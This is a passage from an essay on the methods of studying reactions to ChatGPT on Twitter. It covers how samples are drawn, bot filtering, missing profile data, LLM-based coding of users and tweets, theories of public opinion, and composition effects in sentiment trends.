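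### What the search finds

Researchers have to choose search terms to find tweets. Rauchfleisch and colleagues searched for "chatgpt" and "gpt", then kept only the tweets that contained "chatgpt", "chat-gpt" or "chat gpt". Such a distinctive name brings in few irrelevant posts. Miyazaki and colleagues read 100 tweets for each of their search terms and found that most terms referred to the intended system almost every time. "Copilot" was more ambiguous, so they had to train a classifier to separate tweets about the programming assistant from tweets about aircraft copilots.

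A keyword search can be accurate and still miss many relevant posts. It misses people who post a screenshot with the words "I can't believe this" and people who worry about "AI" without naming a product. It probably also misses many replies, which are where people tend to disagree, because someone replying to a post about ChatGPT often has no need to repeat the name. It also favours some occupations over others. Miyazaki and colleagues found that designers and photographers took a particular interest in image generators, so a search for ChatGPT alone would miss much of what they had to say about AI.

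A hashtag search is even narrower. People add hashtags so that strangers will find their posts, so hashtags attract anyone promoting a product or building an audience. Koonchanok and colleagues used a #ChatGPT collection with about 2,500 tweets a day, compared with about 59,000 in the launch study, although the way the collection's compiler gathered the tweets may explain part of the difference.

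From 7 December 2022, Rauchfleisch and colleagues collected new tweets through Twitter's streaming interface, which could also have distorted the sample. Morstatter, Pfeffer and Liu explain in *When is it Biased?* (2014) that the interface never returned more than 1% of all tweets at a given moment. If a search matched more than that, Twitter sent only a selection and did not publish how it chose them. Morstatter and colleagues showed that, for one popular hashtag in August 2013, the stream understated a morning burst of activity and exaggerated later ones.

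This limit probably had little effect on the launch study. In 2013, users published about 500 million tweets a day, so the limit was around 5 million. Even if Twitter had shrunk considerably by 2022, 59,000 tweets a day would have been far below it. The change of method on 7 December may matter more. A search for older tweets can't find deleted ones, whereas a live stream collects tweets as they are posted. The sample from the first week, when enthusiasm was new, may therefore be missing some tweets that users regretted and deleted.

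Some accounts in a Twitter sample are automated. Miyazaki and colleagues used Botometer, which estimates how likely an account is to be automated, on the 127,547 users who had more than five tweets in their data. They classed 13,315 of these as bots, less than 1% of the users they had originally collected, and removed their 872,893 tweets, which made up 17% of the original total. Such tools also mistake some people for bots, as Rauchfleisch and a co-author described in 2020.

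Koonchanok and colleagues used a simpler rule, treating the most active 1% of users as bots. This is easy to apply, but it also removes people who post about ChatGPT very often, who are presumably among the most engaged. They also removed duplicates, near-duplicates and advertisements, many of them for cryptocurrency. In all, they discarded about a third of their tweets. They thought this strict cleaning might explain why they found a smaller share of neutral tweets than an earlier study had.

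Promoters are harder to remove, because many are real people. In a separate sample of tweets with the hashtags #AI and #ArtificialIntelligence, Miyazaki and colleagues found that cryptocurrency posts increased sharply after the launch of ChatGPT. Those posts also became more positive, which accounted for most of the rise in the sample's average sentiment. The rise is therefore weak evidence that Twitter users were warming to AI.

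Rauchfleisch and colleagues do not describe a separate step for removing bots from the launch study. They told their classifier to assign occupations only to accounts that belonged to individuals, so the analyses by occupation should exclude most companies and news outlets. But tweets from these accounts still count towards the overall percentages of favourable, neutral and unfavourable tweets.

### What the profiles reveal

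Rauchfleisch and colleagues wanted to relate users' jobs and national cultures to the content and timing of their tweets, but many users had not given the necessary information. The table shows the number of users at each stage of the data. The occupation figure includes all users with an identified job, even those whose country the researchers could not identify.

| Users in the launch study | Number | Share of all users |
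|---|---|---|
| Tweeted about ChatGPT | 1,606,270 | 100% |
| Wrote something in the location field | 1,080,332 | 67% |
| Country identified | 715,890 | 45% |
| Occupation identified | 493,946 | 31% |
| Included in the full model of when users joined | 312,858 | 19% |

The full timing model needs both an occupation and a country for each user, so it leaves out four users in five. Rauchfleisch and colleagues checked their results with separate models that used only occupations or only countries, and the findings were similar. This is reassuring about users who supplied only one of the two facts, but about 720,000 users, 45% of the total, supplied neither in a usable form and appear in none of the models.

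Users with no identified occupation probably differ from the rest. They wrote an average of 2.1 tweets each, compared with 2.8 for users with an identified occupation. People who state a job on Twitter may also be prouder of it, more secure in it or more likely to be looking for clients. A novelist whose profile says "author of three thrillers" is counted as a writer, but a copywriter whose profile doesn't mention work is not.

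The languages of the tweets are a clearer sign that profiles are not missing at random. In the launch study, 68.0% of tweets were in English, 12.7% in Japanese, and 4.3% each in French and Spanish. But Japan accounts for only 6.5% of the tweets with an identified country. About 480,000 tweets were in Japanese, but the researchers placed only about 115,000 tweets in Japan. Most people who tweet in Japanese presumably live there, so users in Japan must have been much less likely than others to give a location that the researchers could identify. There is no such gap for France. The ranking of countries therefore partly reflects how willing people in each country are to say where they live.

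Researchers can learn even less about age, the trait on which X's American users differ most in Pew's 2026 figures. Blank cites an attempt to find ages in 398,452 British Twitter profiles that succeeded for only 1,470 (0.37%). Rauchfleisch and colleagues did not try to find their users' ages. Their sample may be much younger than the population, but nobody can tell from the profiles by how much.

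When users did provide information, Rauchfleisch and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, to sort it into categories. For occupations, the model read each profile and chose from the hundreds of job titles in O*NET, the US government's occupational database. Two of the researchers checked the results for 200 randomly chosen users. The model had found an occupation for 66 of them, and the researchers judged 85% to 89% of these reasonable, depending on how their disagreements are counted. With only 66 cases, the true figure could easily be several points higher or lower. "Reasonable" also means only that the job fits the profile, and a user who describes herself as a photographer may only take photographs at weekends.

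For countries, the model read the location field correctly about 96% of the time, though this doesn't measure whether users live where the field says. When the researchers examined whole profiles, they judged 83% of the assigned countries correct. If mistakes about country and occupation are independent, about 30% of the users in the full timing model have at least one wrong label. Random mistakes usually make differences between groups look smaller than they are. Systematic mistakes, such as labeling every founder a manager, could distort the results in other ways.

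The same model classified each tweet's stance. It agreed with a human coder on 87% of 500 tweets, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement). The model was almost as accurate on unfavourable tweets as on favourable ones, which suggests that it was not lenient towards ChatGPT, even though OpenAI makes both. Part of the difficulty lies in the tweets themselves, since three human coders agreed only moderately with one another on an earlier set of 500.

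### Comparing samples from 2022 and 2026

Academics no longer have free access, so a researcher repeating the launch study for an AI system released in 2026 would have to buy the posts through X's API, which few universities could afford. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires X to give qualifying researchers access to public data for studies of "systemic risks" in the EU, but the European Commission fined X in December 2025, partly for failing to provide that access. A study of how people received a new chatbot might not qualify anyway.

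Researchers who can get the data can still run large studies. *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem* (Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues, 2026), for example, included posts on X from the 2024 US election. Researchers can also return to older collections, but these are often less complete than they look. Miyazaki and colleagues planned to share only tweet IDs, in line with Twitter's rules, so anyone who wants the text must get it from X again. Accounts also disappear. When Rauchfleisch and colleagues revisited a sample of 500 users in early 2025, they could open only 392 of the profiles.

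Even someone with perfect access in both 2020 and 2024 would observe different people. Di Martino and colleagues examined links to news sites in political posts and found that the share leading to left or centre-left sources fell from 64% on Twitter in 2020 to 44% on X in 2024. They also compared how users divided their attention among 79 news sites, on a scale where 1 means an identical division. By this measure, Twitter in 2020 was more similar to Bluesky, a rival platform, in 2024 (0.61) than to X in 2024 (0.48).

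Users who were active in both elections changed their political leaning little on average, so most of the shift seems to come from changes in who was active. This agrees with Törnberg's finding, though Di Martino and colleagues observed what people shared rather than asking them. Their evidence is about political posts, and the mix of people who post about AI may have changed less, or in other ways.

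Such a change could alter the share of favourable posts even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose that 40% of Democrats' posts about AI are favourable and 60% of Republicans' posts are, and that these rates stay fixed. If Democrats lead by 45 points, writing 72.5% of the posts to Republicans' 27.5%, then 45.5% of all posts are favourable. If Republicans then move 5 points ahead, with 52.5% of the posts, the favourable share rises to 50.5%. This five-point increase is entirely a *composition effect*, a change in an average caused by a change in who is speaking. It equals a quarter of the gap between the parties because the Republican share of posts rose by 25 points. If Democrats and Republicans felt the same about AI, the swing would have no effect.

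A researcher could reduce the problem by comparing programmers in 2022 with programmers in 2026, and doing the same for illustrators. But the programmers who still post on X may differ from those who have left, and their profiles are unlikely to show the differences.

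## Why might an unrepresentative sample be a strength?

Rauchfleisch and colleagues call the skew in a sample of tweets "for once, a strength" because they wanted to study how people with a stake in AI argue over what it means, not what the average citizen thinks of it. They write that such people are unusually common on Twitter, which has many technology enthusiasts, consultants, trainers, academics and public intellectuals.

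A Twitter search can find far more of the people a researcher wants to study than a random survey would. In the imaginary town of 10,000 adults, a probability survey of 500 people would reach about 25 programmers, of whom about ten had posted about the chatbot. A search of Twitter would find all 200 programmers who had posted about it, along with what they wrote. Researchers in other fields select people this way without much controversy. Someone studying how a parliament passed a law, for example, will interview legislators and lobbyists rather than a random sample of citizens.

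The argument works only if the public debate matters in its own right, not just as a rough guide to what everyone thinks. The people debating on Twitter must also be the ones with a stake in AI, or at least people who influence others.

### Blumer's objection to polls

The best theoretical support comes from the sociologist Blumer, whom the launch study doesn't cite. His *Symbolic Interactionism* (1969) reprints a talk he gave to fellow sociologists in December 1947, when pollsters had great prestige for predicting elections. He argued that even if people answer pollsters accurately, polls miss public opinion because they treat society as a collection of separate individuals who all count the same.

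Blumer thought that public opinion forms mostly through organised groups with their own interests, such as companies, trade associations, unions and farmers' organisations. Their leaders take positions for the group, even though many members may be indifferent or disagree. The groups then use letters, petitions, lobbyists and personal meetings to press their views on decision-makers, who weigh each view by the backing it seems to have. For Blumer, public opinion is the pattern of views that reaches the people who must act on it, so a view that never reaches them has no effect.

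Suppose a school board has to decide whether pupils may use a chatbot. The teachers' union objects, a software company offers free training, and forty parents write in. A poll might show that 55% of local adults favour the chatbot, but the board wouldn't learn how much those adults care or what they will do if they lose. As Blumer put it, a poll doesn't reveal whether a respondent is an archbishop or an itinerant labourer.

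He still thought polls, which sample individuals, suited the study of things people do as individuals, such as voting, buying toothpaste and going to the cinema. By the same reasoning, a survey is the right way to find out how many people use ChatGPT.

Ten years before Blumer's talk, the psychologist Allport complained in *Toward a Science of Public Opinion* that writing about public opinion was full of analogies and personifications that got in the way of clear thinking. His complaint applies to phrases such as "society is making sense of AI". A researcher has to be able to say which people did the thinking. Blumer could have agreed that only individuals hold opinions and still insisted that some individuals' opinions carry more weight.

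Some researchers now use Blumer's work to defend the study of digital traces. *Public Opinion and the Classical Tradition* (2021) argues that scholars writing before surveys became common saw public opinion as social and constantly changing, and that their work strongly justifies analysing the text and sentiment of online posts.

However, Blumer's talk supports the launch study less than this suggests. The percentage of favourable tweets counts every tweet equally, just as a poll counts every respondent equally. Blumer also doubted that a person's occupation shows how much they matter in forming opinion on an issue, and occupation is one of the few things that Rauchfleisch and colleagues know about their users. Their analysis by occupation leaves out unions, companies and professional associations, the groups that mattered most to Blumer.

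Blumer suggested, as a hunch, starting with the people who have to act and tracing the views that reach them back to their origins. To study reactions to ChatGPT, a researcher might ask the school board which complaints and promises it had heard, then find out which of those started on Twitter. This would probably take far fewer than 3.8 million tweets.

### Issue publics and opinion leaders

Blumer also defined "a public" as the people who are discussing a particular issue at a given time, according to New World Encyclopedia's *Public opinion*. Each issue has its own public, which forms when the issue arises and disappears when people resolve it. Political scientists use the related term *issue public* for the minority of citizens who care enough about a subject to follow it closely. For example, a farmer may belong to the issue public for water rights but pay no attention to foreign policy.

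If the public for ChatGPT is everyone who discussed it, then the 1.6 million users in the launch study are a large part of that public, rather than a poor sample of a different one. But that public also includes people who discussed ChatGPT in staff rooms, in lectures and on other websites. A tweet also doesn't show that its author cares much about the subject. The data include someone who posted a single joke about ChatGPT but leave out a translator who worried about it every day and posted nothing.

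Research on opinion leaders gives another reason to study the people who talk. In a study of the 1940 US presidential election, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues found that voters often learned about the campaign from people they knew. They suggested that ideas travel in two steps, from the media to attentive people and from them to everyone else. In a later study, Lazarsfeld and Elihu Katz found that people turn to different leaders on different subjects, often taking advice on fashion from one friend and asking another about politics.

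If the people who tweeted about ChatGPT were opinion leaders on technology, their views would matter more than those of the same number of other people. But opinion leaders are people whom others trust, often because they know them personally. *Public Opinion about the Health Care System*, an encyclopedia article, gives clergy, prominent physicians, and local business and civic leaders as examples. On chatbots, the opinion leader may be a nephew who writes software and has never used Twitter. To identify the opinion leaders, a researcher would have to ask other people where they got their ideas about ChatGPT.

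### How tweets reach people who don't use Twitter

Journalists are the best-documented route from Twitter to a wider audience. In March 2016, Shannon McGregor and Logan Molyneux asked 212 American journalists to rate how newsworthy different items were. Nieman Lab reports that inexperienced journalists and those who routinely used Twitter at work rated anonymous tweets, shown without context, as newsworthy as Associated Press headlines.

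This suggests, but doesn't prove, that using Twitter changes what journalists regard as news. The journalists chose how much to use Twitter, and those who already thought well of tweets may have used it more. With only 212 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference between the ratings of tweets and headlines.

*Watching the Democratic debate tonight* (McGregor, 2019) also describes 385 news stories about the 2016 US presidential election that used social media to report public opinion. Nearly three-quarters used posts or figures from social media to show which candidate was ahead or behind. One Washington Post reporter told McGregor that, based on the number of online mentions, he could say definitively on the morning after a debate that Bernie Sanders had won.

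McGregor interviewed 18 journalists who had written such stories. Many began with a theory and then looked for posts to illustrate it. They found these posts through Dataminr, a service that flags tweets attracting attention, or in their own timelines, even though journalists mostly follow other journalists. Because McGregor chose only stories that used social media in this way, her study shows how journalists use tweets but not how often.

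Readers may treat quoted tweets as a sign of what people in general think. Ross, Chadwick and Vaccari (2021) suggest that online popularity figures and comments may affect beliefs about public opinion as much as polls do, even when those figures and comments are unrepresentative.

Some tweets reach people who never use Twitter, through journalists. Two days after ChatGPT's launch, for example, Bloomberg was describing Twitter users' experiments with it. But journalists pass on only a tiny selection, and McGregor warns that it favours the loudest and most polarised opinions. A researcher interested in influence should therefore focus mainly on the posts that journalists saw and used, rather than on the average of 3.8 million tweets, most of which few people read. It can still be hard to tell who influenced whom, because Twitter users take many of their subjects from the news.

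McGregor objects to journalists presenting tweets as the voice of the electorate, but she doesn't think tweets are useless. *Social Media as Public Opinion*, the academic version of her study, treats public opinion as a representation that depends on the methods and data behind it. A later paper, *Taking the Temperature of the Room*, examines how political campaigns use social media to learn about the public. It suggests that this data, though unrepresentative, may answer Blumer's complaint that surveys miss the social side of opinion.

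### What tweets about AI have revealed

If a skewed sample is useful, it should reveal parts of the debate over AI that a survey would probably miss. In *ChatGPT in the public eye*, Cohen, Khavkin and colleagues (2024) looked for ethical criticism in 368,359 English-language tweets from 13 February to 4 June 2023, starting shortly after the period covered by the launch study. They removed duplicates and tweets that nobody had liked, shared or answered, which left 178,416. ChatGPT then proposed topics from about 2,000 of the tweets with the most engagement, grouped the topics under five headings, and sorted all the remaining tweets into these five or "other".

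The researchers also read the profiles of the people who posted the 50 most engaging tweets on each topic, 250 in all, and sorted them into groups such as academics, journalists and business promoters.

| Topic | Share of tweets analysed | Prominent among the authors of the most engaging tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns | 28.2% | Creative professionals, laypeople and anonymous users |
| AI in various industries | 14.7% | Business promoters |
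| Ethics | 13.6% | Academics, journalists and commentators |
| Comparison and advancement of AI | 13.4% | Business promoters |
| Functionality | 12.2% | Software and creative professionals, business promoters |
| Other | 17.8% | Not analysed |

The contrast between "Ethics" and "Concerns" is the most interesting result. Tweets about ethics used ideas that academics had developed for earlier algorithms, such as bias, transparency and accountability. Tweets about concerns dealt more with problems specific to a system that writes, including invented citations and banal prose. "Concerns" had about twice as many tweets, but the typical critical tweet about ethics received more engagement, up to one and a half times as much in late May. Cohen and colleagues conclude that academics had brought their vocabulary into the wider conversation, while other users were developing new criticisms of their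 own.

Surveys rarely show who introduces an idea and who takes it up, so this is the kind of finding a skewed sample can provide. The evidence for it is thin, though. It rests on 50 tweets per topic and the users who posted them, and the researchers did not trace particular ideas from one user to the next. Many people may have arrived at similar criticisms independently, especially after ChatGPT gave them a biased answer.

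The percentages are less informative than they look. "Concerns" and "Ethics" together make up 41.8% of the tweets, but the researchers searched for tweets that named the chatbot and contained an evaluative word. Of the ten such words that the paper gives as examples, only "great" and "impressed" are clearly favourable, while the others include "fake", "bad", "damage", "wrong" and "dangerous", so the search was bound to find a lot of criticism. Many tweets under the two critical headings were also neutral in tone, and only about a fifth of all the tweets analysed were both on a critical topic and negative.

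*Communicative AI in the scientific public sphere* (2025) compared Twitter conversations about ChatGPT with conversations about image generators. People who discussed ChatGPT wrote more about the technology, while those who discussed image generators wrote more about what one could do with them. Comments on ChatGPT's technology were mixed, and comments on its uses were more positive. A survey question about whether people approve of AI would blur these differences, but researchers who know about them can write separate questions about the technology and its uses.

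The dispute over the AI-made children's book shows in more detail what people were arguing about. The user had spent a weekend making the book with ChatGPT and Midjourney. Rauchfleisch and colleagues reprint ten widely shared responses, all hostile. One person, whose sister had recently illustrated a children's novel for about $3,000, asked what would happen to artists who were already underpaid. A teacher in Spain asked people not to buy such books, warning that otherwise there would be no culture made by humans. Others wrote that the tools depended on stolen art, or that the user was claiming credit for very little work.

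Few pollsters in December 2022 would have thought to ask about illustrators' fees or who deserves credit for a book made in a weekend. People who knew the trade raised these points. On this evidence, Rauchfleisch and colleagues are right that invested people can reveal what a dispute is about, including to researchers who later design surveys.

They also use the episode to support the broader claim that people whose work overlaps with what ChatGPT does, particularly in writing, may see it as a threat. The ten responses fit this claim poorly. The classifier placed six of the people who wrote them in the visual arts and one in teaching, and it found no occupation for the other three. These labels are rough, since one of the "graphic designers" is a self-described children's author and illustrator. But most of the responses are complaints about art or the treatment of artists, and none of them,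 as printed, mentions ChatGPT. They are presumably in the data because they quoted the original post, which mentioned it.

Some of the anger at image generators that Miyazaki and colleagues found among illustrators may therefore appear in the launch study as an unfavourable stance towards a chatbot. Over the full nine weeks, users in jobs that demand more writing were less likely to post something favourable than something neutral, but no more likely to post something unfavourable. The fury over the book may not have been typical of how writers responded to ChatGPT.

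### Are the people who post the people with a stake?

Rauchfleisch and colleagues list groups that are especially common on Twitter, but they give no source for the list and do not compare their users with the workforce. Part of the list would be hard to check by their method, because "enthusiast" and "public intellectual" are not jobs in the official classification. The list is still plausible, since programmers are the largest occupational group in their data.

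A better test would compare each occupation's share of the American users in the launch study with its share of American jobs. The researchers already have the labels they need. They might find that consultants are heavily over-represented, as they expect, or that some groups with a large stake in AI are almost absent.

People with a stake in AI don't necessarily post about it. Call centre workers have at least as much to lose from a good chatbot as management consultants do, but less professional reason to tweet about it. Rauchfleisch and colleagues acknowledge that Twitter under-represents manual work relative to technology jobs. Their argument works best for people who both have a stake in AI and are used to speaking in public, and these are often the people with the most to gain.

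Even within one occupation, the people who post may be unusual. Suppose that 400 of the imaginary town's 500 programmers like the chatbot and 100 dislike it. If 180 of those who like it and 20 of those who dislike it post about it, then 90% of the programmers who post like the chatbot, compared with 80% of all the programmers. The sample includes plenty of programmers, as the researcher wanted, but still gives the wrong figure for what programmers think. Sampling more members of a group makes the results more precise, but it doesn't make those members typical of the group.

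Rauchfleisch and colleagues could reply that silent programmers took no part in the negotiation they set out to study. That reply works if the researchers describe only the negotiation, but not if they use the tweets to explain how programmers or writers in general see their prospects. Comparisons between occupations are also reliable only if the same kinds of people post in each. If contented programmers post and contented novelists don't, the two professions will seem to disagree more than they do.

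### Posts as performance

People also tweet to attract clients, amuse their followers or show which side they are on. In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) examined the websites of six chatbots, statements by prominent technology figures on X and elsewhere, and New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024. He argues that powerful promoters started the excitement about chatbots by making exaggerated promises, and that users and journalists sustained it by repeating those promises. He says such promoters don't much care whether their claims are true, so they are not exactly lying.

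Bareis studied prominent figures, not ordinary users, so he can't say how much of the talk on Twitter was promotion. Cohen and colleagues give some indication, as they found that business promoters were prominent among those who wrote the most engaging tweets in three of their five topics. Critics can also perform for an audience. An illustrator who denounces an AI-made book may win approval from other illustrators, and a harsh post usually does better than a hesitant one.

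Self-promotion is less of a problem for Rauchfleisch and colleagues than for researchers who want to measure sincere opinion. They see public debate as a contest between interests, so for them a consultant's sales pitch for ChatGPT is part of what there is to study.

However, the launch study's research questions are about "attitudes toward ChatGPT". A sales pitch shows what a consultant thinks will sell, and he may have doubts he keeps to himself. To learn about attitudes, researchers would need to hear from the same people when they have nothing to gain. Cohen and colleagues suggest surveying or interviewing people who have posted about ChatGPT, mainly to find out how they had used it. The same interviews could show how closely the posts match what the people who wrote them think.

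### From Twitter users to "societies"

Conclusions drawn from these samples tend to be broader than the evidence supports. Cohen and colleagues studied English-language tweets that contained certain words and that somebody had liked, shared or answered. Yet they conclude that "the public" adopts some criticisms of AI and develops others. Rauchfleisch and colleagues set out to study invested people, but conclude that debates like the one about ChatGPT map divisions in society and offer "a preview of possible futures".

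Such phrases can be defended if they mean that the argument on Twitter shaped what happened elsewhere. A society can settle what a technology means through an argument that few of its members join, as happens with most laws and many technical standards. Supporting this claim requires evidence that employers, schools or legislators responded to the argument on Twitter. The research on journalists provides a little evidence of this kind for election news, but the launch study measures nothing outside Twitter.

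A reader can check a claim about "society" or "the public" by replacing those words with "people who posted about ChatGPT on Twitter". The finding that users in programming jobs tended to join the conversation early still holds after this change. The claim about possible futures becomes much weaker, because it then depends on whether those people will get what they want.

Rauchfleisch and colleagues partly recognise this when they call for surveys to check their findings. A survey of people who never posted could show whether people who write for a living are generally less keen on ChatGPT than people who work with numbers, but it could hardly validate a description of what was said on Twitter. The call for surveys therefore makes sense only if the findings are meant to apply beyond the people who posted.

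Tweets from countries that score high on "uncertainty avoidance", a measure of how uncomfortable people are with ambiguity, were less likely to be favourable to ChatGPT. People in these countries may have been more cautious about the technology, but Rauchfleisch and colleagues point out that they also worry more about privacy on social media and are less likely to express strong opinions there. The researchers can't tell from the tweets whether people were cautious about ChatGPT or about Twitter, so they recommend surveying people directly.

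## When tweets turn more critical, have people changed their minds?

Tweets about ChatGPT became slightly less favourable in the weeks after its launch. *ChatGPT: A Meta-Analysis after 2.5 Months* (Leiter, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used software to score 334,808 tweets with the hashtag #ChatGPT as negative (0), neutral (1) or positive (2). The weekly average rose at first to a peak of about 1.15, then began to decline in January 2023 and reached a low of 1.10. Neutral tweets replaced some of the positive ones, while the share of negative tweets stayed about the same.

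Rauchfleisch and colleagues conclude that tweets about ChatGPT became more critical because more sceptical people joined the conversation, not because of "a change of heart among early adopters". If they are right, the first tweets made ChatGPT seem more popular than it was at the time.

The decline may also have been brief. Koonchanok and colleagues found that negative tweets fell from 21.75% of their collection in December 2022 to 13.94% in June 2023, while positive tweets rose from 35.79% to 37.97%. But this improvement is no better evidence of persuasion than the earlier decline. If critics lost interest and people with something to sell kept posting, the tone would have improved without anyone changing their mind about ChatGPT.

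### Two ways for an average to fall

Suppose only programmers and writers tweet about a chatbot. On a scale from −1 to +1, programmers' tweets average +0.4 and writers' tweets average −0.1. In the first month, programmers write 80% of the tweets, so the overall average is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−0.1) = 0.30. In the second month, more writers join in, and each group writes half of the tweets. The overall average halves to 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = 0.15, although no one has changed their mind.

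A change in opinion alone can produce the same fall. If programmers still write 80% of the tweets but both groups become less favourable by 0.15, their averages fall to +0.25 and −0.25. The overall average is then 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × (−0.25), which is also 0.15. A chart of the overall average would look the same in both cases.

A researcher who knows each group's share and average can tell the two cases apart. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published the standard method in 1955. It splits the change in the overall average into two parts, each added up over all the groups:

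- the change in a group's share × the group's average stance
- the change in a group's average stance × the group's share

The second number in each line is the midpoint between its values in the two periods. The first part is the composition effect. In the first example, programmers contribute −0.3 × 0.4 = −0.12 and writers contribute 0.3 × (−0.1) = −0.03, which add up to the whole fall of 0.15. In the second example, the shares don't change, so the first part is zero and the second part accounts for the whole change.

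Most real changes are probably a mixture. Suppose the shares move to 50/50 and the programmers' average also falls from +0.4 to +0.3. The overall average then falls from 0.30 to 0.10. The composition effect is −0.3 × 0.35 + 0.3 × (−0.1) = −0.135, and the fall in the programmers' average contributes 0.65 × (−0.1) = −0.065.

Even the second part doesn't necessarily mean that people changed their minds, because the programmers who tweet in one month may not be the same people who tweet in the next. To rule out this change in who is tweeting within the group, the researcher has to follow the same people over time.

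### Who was favourable, and who joined early?

Rauchfleisch and colleagues inferred the composition effect from regression models, without calculating this decomposition. They used the models to find out which users were favourable and which joined early.

They took three scores for each of 547 occupations from O*NET, the database they had also used to classify users' jobs. The scores rate how much skill in writing, programming and mathematics a job requires, on scales that run from around 0 to 5 or 6 in these data. One model compared favourable and unfavourable tweets with neutral ones, using 878,264 tweets. Another estimated how soon each of 312,858 users first tweeted about ChatGPT. Both models adjusted for the user's country. The table shows the coefficient for one extra point of each skill, with an asterisk if it is statistically significant at the 5% level.

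| Skill | Favourable rather than neutral (odds ratio) | Unfavourable rather than neutral (odds ratio) | Earlier first tweet (ratio of joining rates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | −0.104* (0.90) | 0.002 (1.00) | −0.027* (0.97) |
| Programming | −0.017 (0.98) | 0.009 (1.01) | 0.095* (1.10) |
| Mathematics | 0.087* (1.09) | −0.060* (0.94) | 0.014 (1.01) |

Over the nine weeks, there were about six favourable tweets for every ten neutral ones. An odds ratio of 0.90 means that one extra point of writing skill goes with about 5.4 favourable tweets per ten neutral ones, rather than six. For a typical mix of tweets, this would lower the favourable share from 30.6% to about 28.4%, while an extra point of mathematics skill would raise it to nearly 33%. These differences are small, especially since one point is a big step on the writing scale, which has a standard deviation of only 0.6.

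The last column compares how quickly users started tweeting about ChatGPT. At any given moment, among users who had not yet done so, those with one more point of programming skill were starting at a rate about 10% higher. From the bottom to the top of the programming scale, the difference is about 60%. Statisticians, information security analysts, programmers and web developers were among the first to start, while technical writers, authors and editors generally started later.

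For a change in occupations to sour the tone, the people who join early must also be the more favourable ones. The table gives little support for this. In their abstract, Rauchfleisch and colleagues treat programming and mathematics together as technical skills that go with both early entry and favourable tweets, but in these models each skill goes with only one of the two. Programmers joined early and were no more favourable than other users with similar skills in writing and mathematics. People in mathematical jobs were more favourable but did not clearly join earlier. (In an alternative model, which used how important each skill is to a job rather than the level required, mathematics was linked to slightly earlier entry.)

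Only writing skill fits the explanation, because people in jobs that demand more writing were both less favourable and later to join the conversation. But the link between writing skill and joining later is so weak that it can't have increased these people's share of the conversation much.

### Did sceptics sour the conversation?

The most direct evidence for the composition effect comes from a supplementary model. Rauchfleisch and colleagues scored each tweet as −1, 0 or +1, averaged the scores for each of 312,847 users, and tested whether this average depended on the day the user first tweeted about ChatGPT. The average was about 0.001 lower for each day later that a user joined the discussion. Over the nine weeks this adds up to roughly 0.06, equivalent to six in every hundred users being neutral instead of favourable. Because the published coefficient has only three decimal places, the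 unrounded figure for the nine weeks could be between about 0.03 and 0.09.

The researchers take this result as support for their view that the conversation became more critical because different people were tweeting. The result shows that people who joined the conversation later were, on average, a little less favourable, but it doesn't explain why.

Occupation explains little of the decline. The researchers attribute it mainly to late joiners in jobs that demand more writing, but the decline of 0.001 a day in their model is what remains after holding skills, occupation and country constant. In the same model, one extra point of writing skill lowers a user's average by only 0.022. Even if the last people to join had scored a full point higher on writing than the first, this would account for little more than a third of a 0.06 decline, and the real difference in writing skill was surely much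 smaller. Differences between countries may even have raised the average over time, since users in more individualistic countries joined earlier but were less favourable.

The late joiners could still have been more sceptical for reasons that a job title doesn't reveal, which would also be a composition effect. People who love new gadgets, for example, probably hear about them first, whatever they do for a living.

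However, the entry-day result would look much the same if everyone had become less positive about ChatGPT. Suppose the average stance falls from 0.30 in December to 0.14 in January, and a fifth of January's users had also tweeted in December. The table shows two ways this fall could happen.

| | December users' tweets in December | December users' tweets in January | New users' tweets in January | All tweets in January |
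|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics joined | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Everyone cooled | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

For simplicity, the table assumes that each user tweets once a month. In both rows, people who joined in January have a lower average than people who joined in December. In the second row, this is only because the newcomers' tweets all date from January, when everyone was less keen, while the December users' averages include their earlier, more favourable tweets. In a model with one average per user, later entry is associated with a less favourable stance in both cases. Looking at the December users' January tweets would distinguish the two cases, but the model doesn't separate those tweets from the earlier ones.

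The problem is worst for people who tweeted only once. They joined the discussion on the same day they tweeted, so nobody can separate the effect of joining late from the effect of tweeting late. The launch study averaged only 2.4 tweets per user, so it probably included many one-time users. Someone who first tweeted in January may also have been impressed in December and changed their mind before tweeting.

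Rauchfleisch and colleagues describe their data as cross-sectional, meaning they compare different people rather than following the same people over time. They accept that this prevents them from establishing causes. It also prevents them from ruling out that people changed their minds. Their explanation may well be correct, but they can't test it against that possibility with the models they report.

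### The first week

Haque and colleagues studied English tweets posted on 5–7 December 2022, near the beginning of the conversation. Among the users whose occupations they identified, people working in software were the most common, followed by academics and students. This agrees with the launch study's finding that programmers joined early.

They sorted the tweets into nine topics, and two of them each hand-labelled the same 100 randomly chosen tweets per topic. Of the tweets about entertainment and creativity, 92% were positive, compared with 81% for software development and 75% for future careers. The share was lower for tweets about education (52% positive, 32% negative) and tweets that tested ChatGPT with questions (38% positive, 22% negative). The simple average across the nine topics is 70% positive.

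That is more than twice the 30.6% in the launch study, but the difference is poor evidence that enthusiasm collapsed. Koonchanok and colleagues classed only 35.79% of tweets from December as positive, and they began collecting on the same day as Haque and colleagues. So most of the gap probably comes from how the researchers labelled the tweets. Haque and colleagues looked at attached screenshots. If someone posts a prompt for a Shakespearean scene from *Friends* with a picture of the result, a human reader can see that they are enjoying themselves, but software that reads only the words may well class the tweet as neutral.

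Because some topics draw more positive tweets than others, the overall tone could also change when the mix of topics does. Suppose that half the tweets are about entertainment and half about education, with the positive shares that Haque and colleagues found, so that 72% are positive overall. If education then grows to 80% of the tweets, the overall figure falls to 60%. The same people could be writing all of them. Someone who posted funny poems in December and worried about homework in January may have held both views all along.

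Topics did change during these weeks. In Koonchanok and colleagues' ranking of subjects, education rose from third in December to first in January, when schools and universities were starting a new term. Leiter and colleagues suggest that a different change of topics explains why Japanese tweets became more favourable while English ones became less so. Japanese users gradually wrote more about business and technology and less about news and social concerns, the topics with the most negative tweets.

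### Early and late users in Japan

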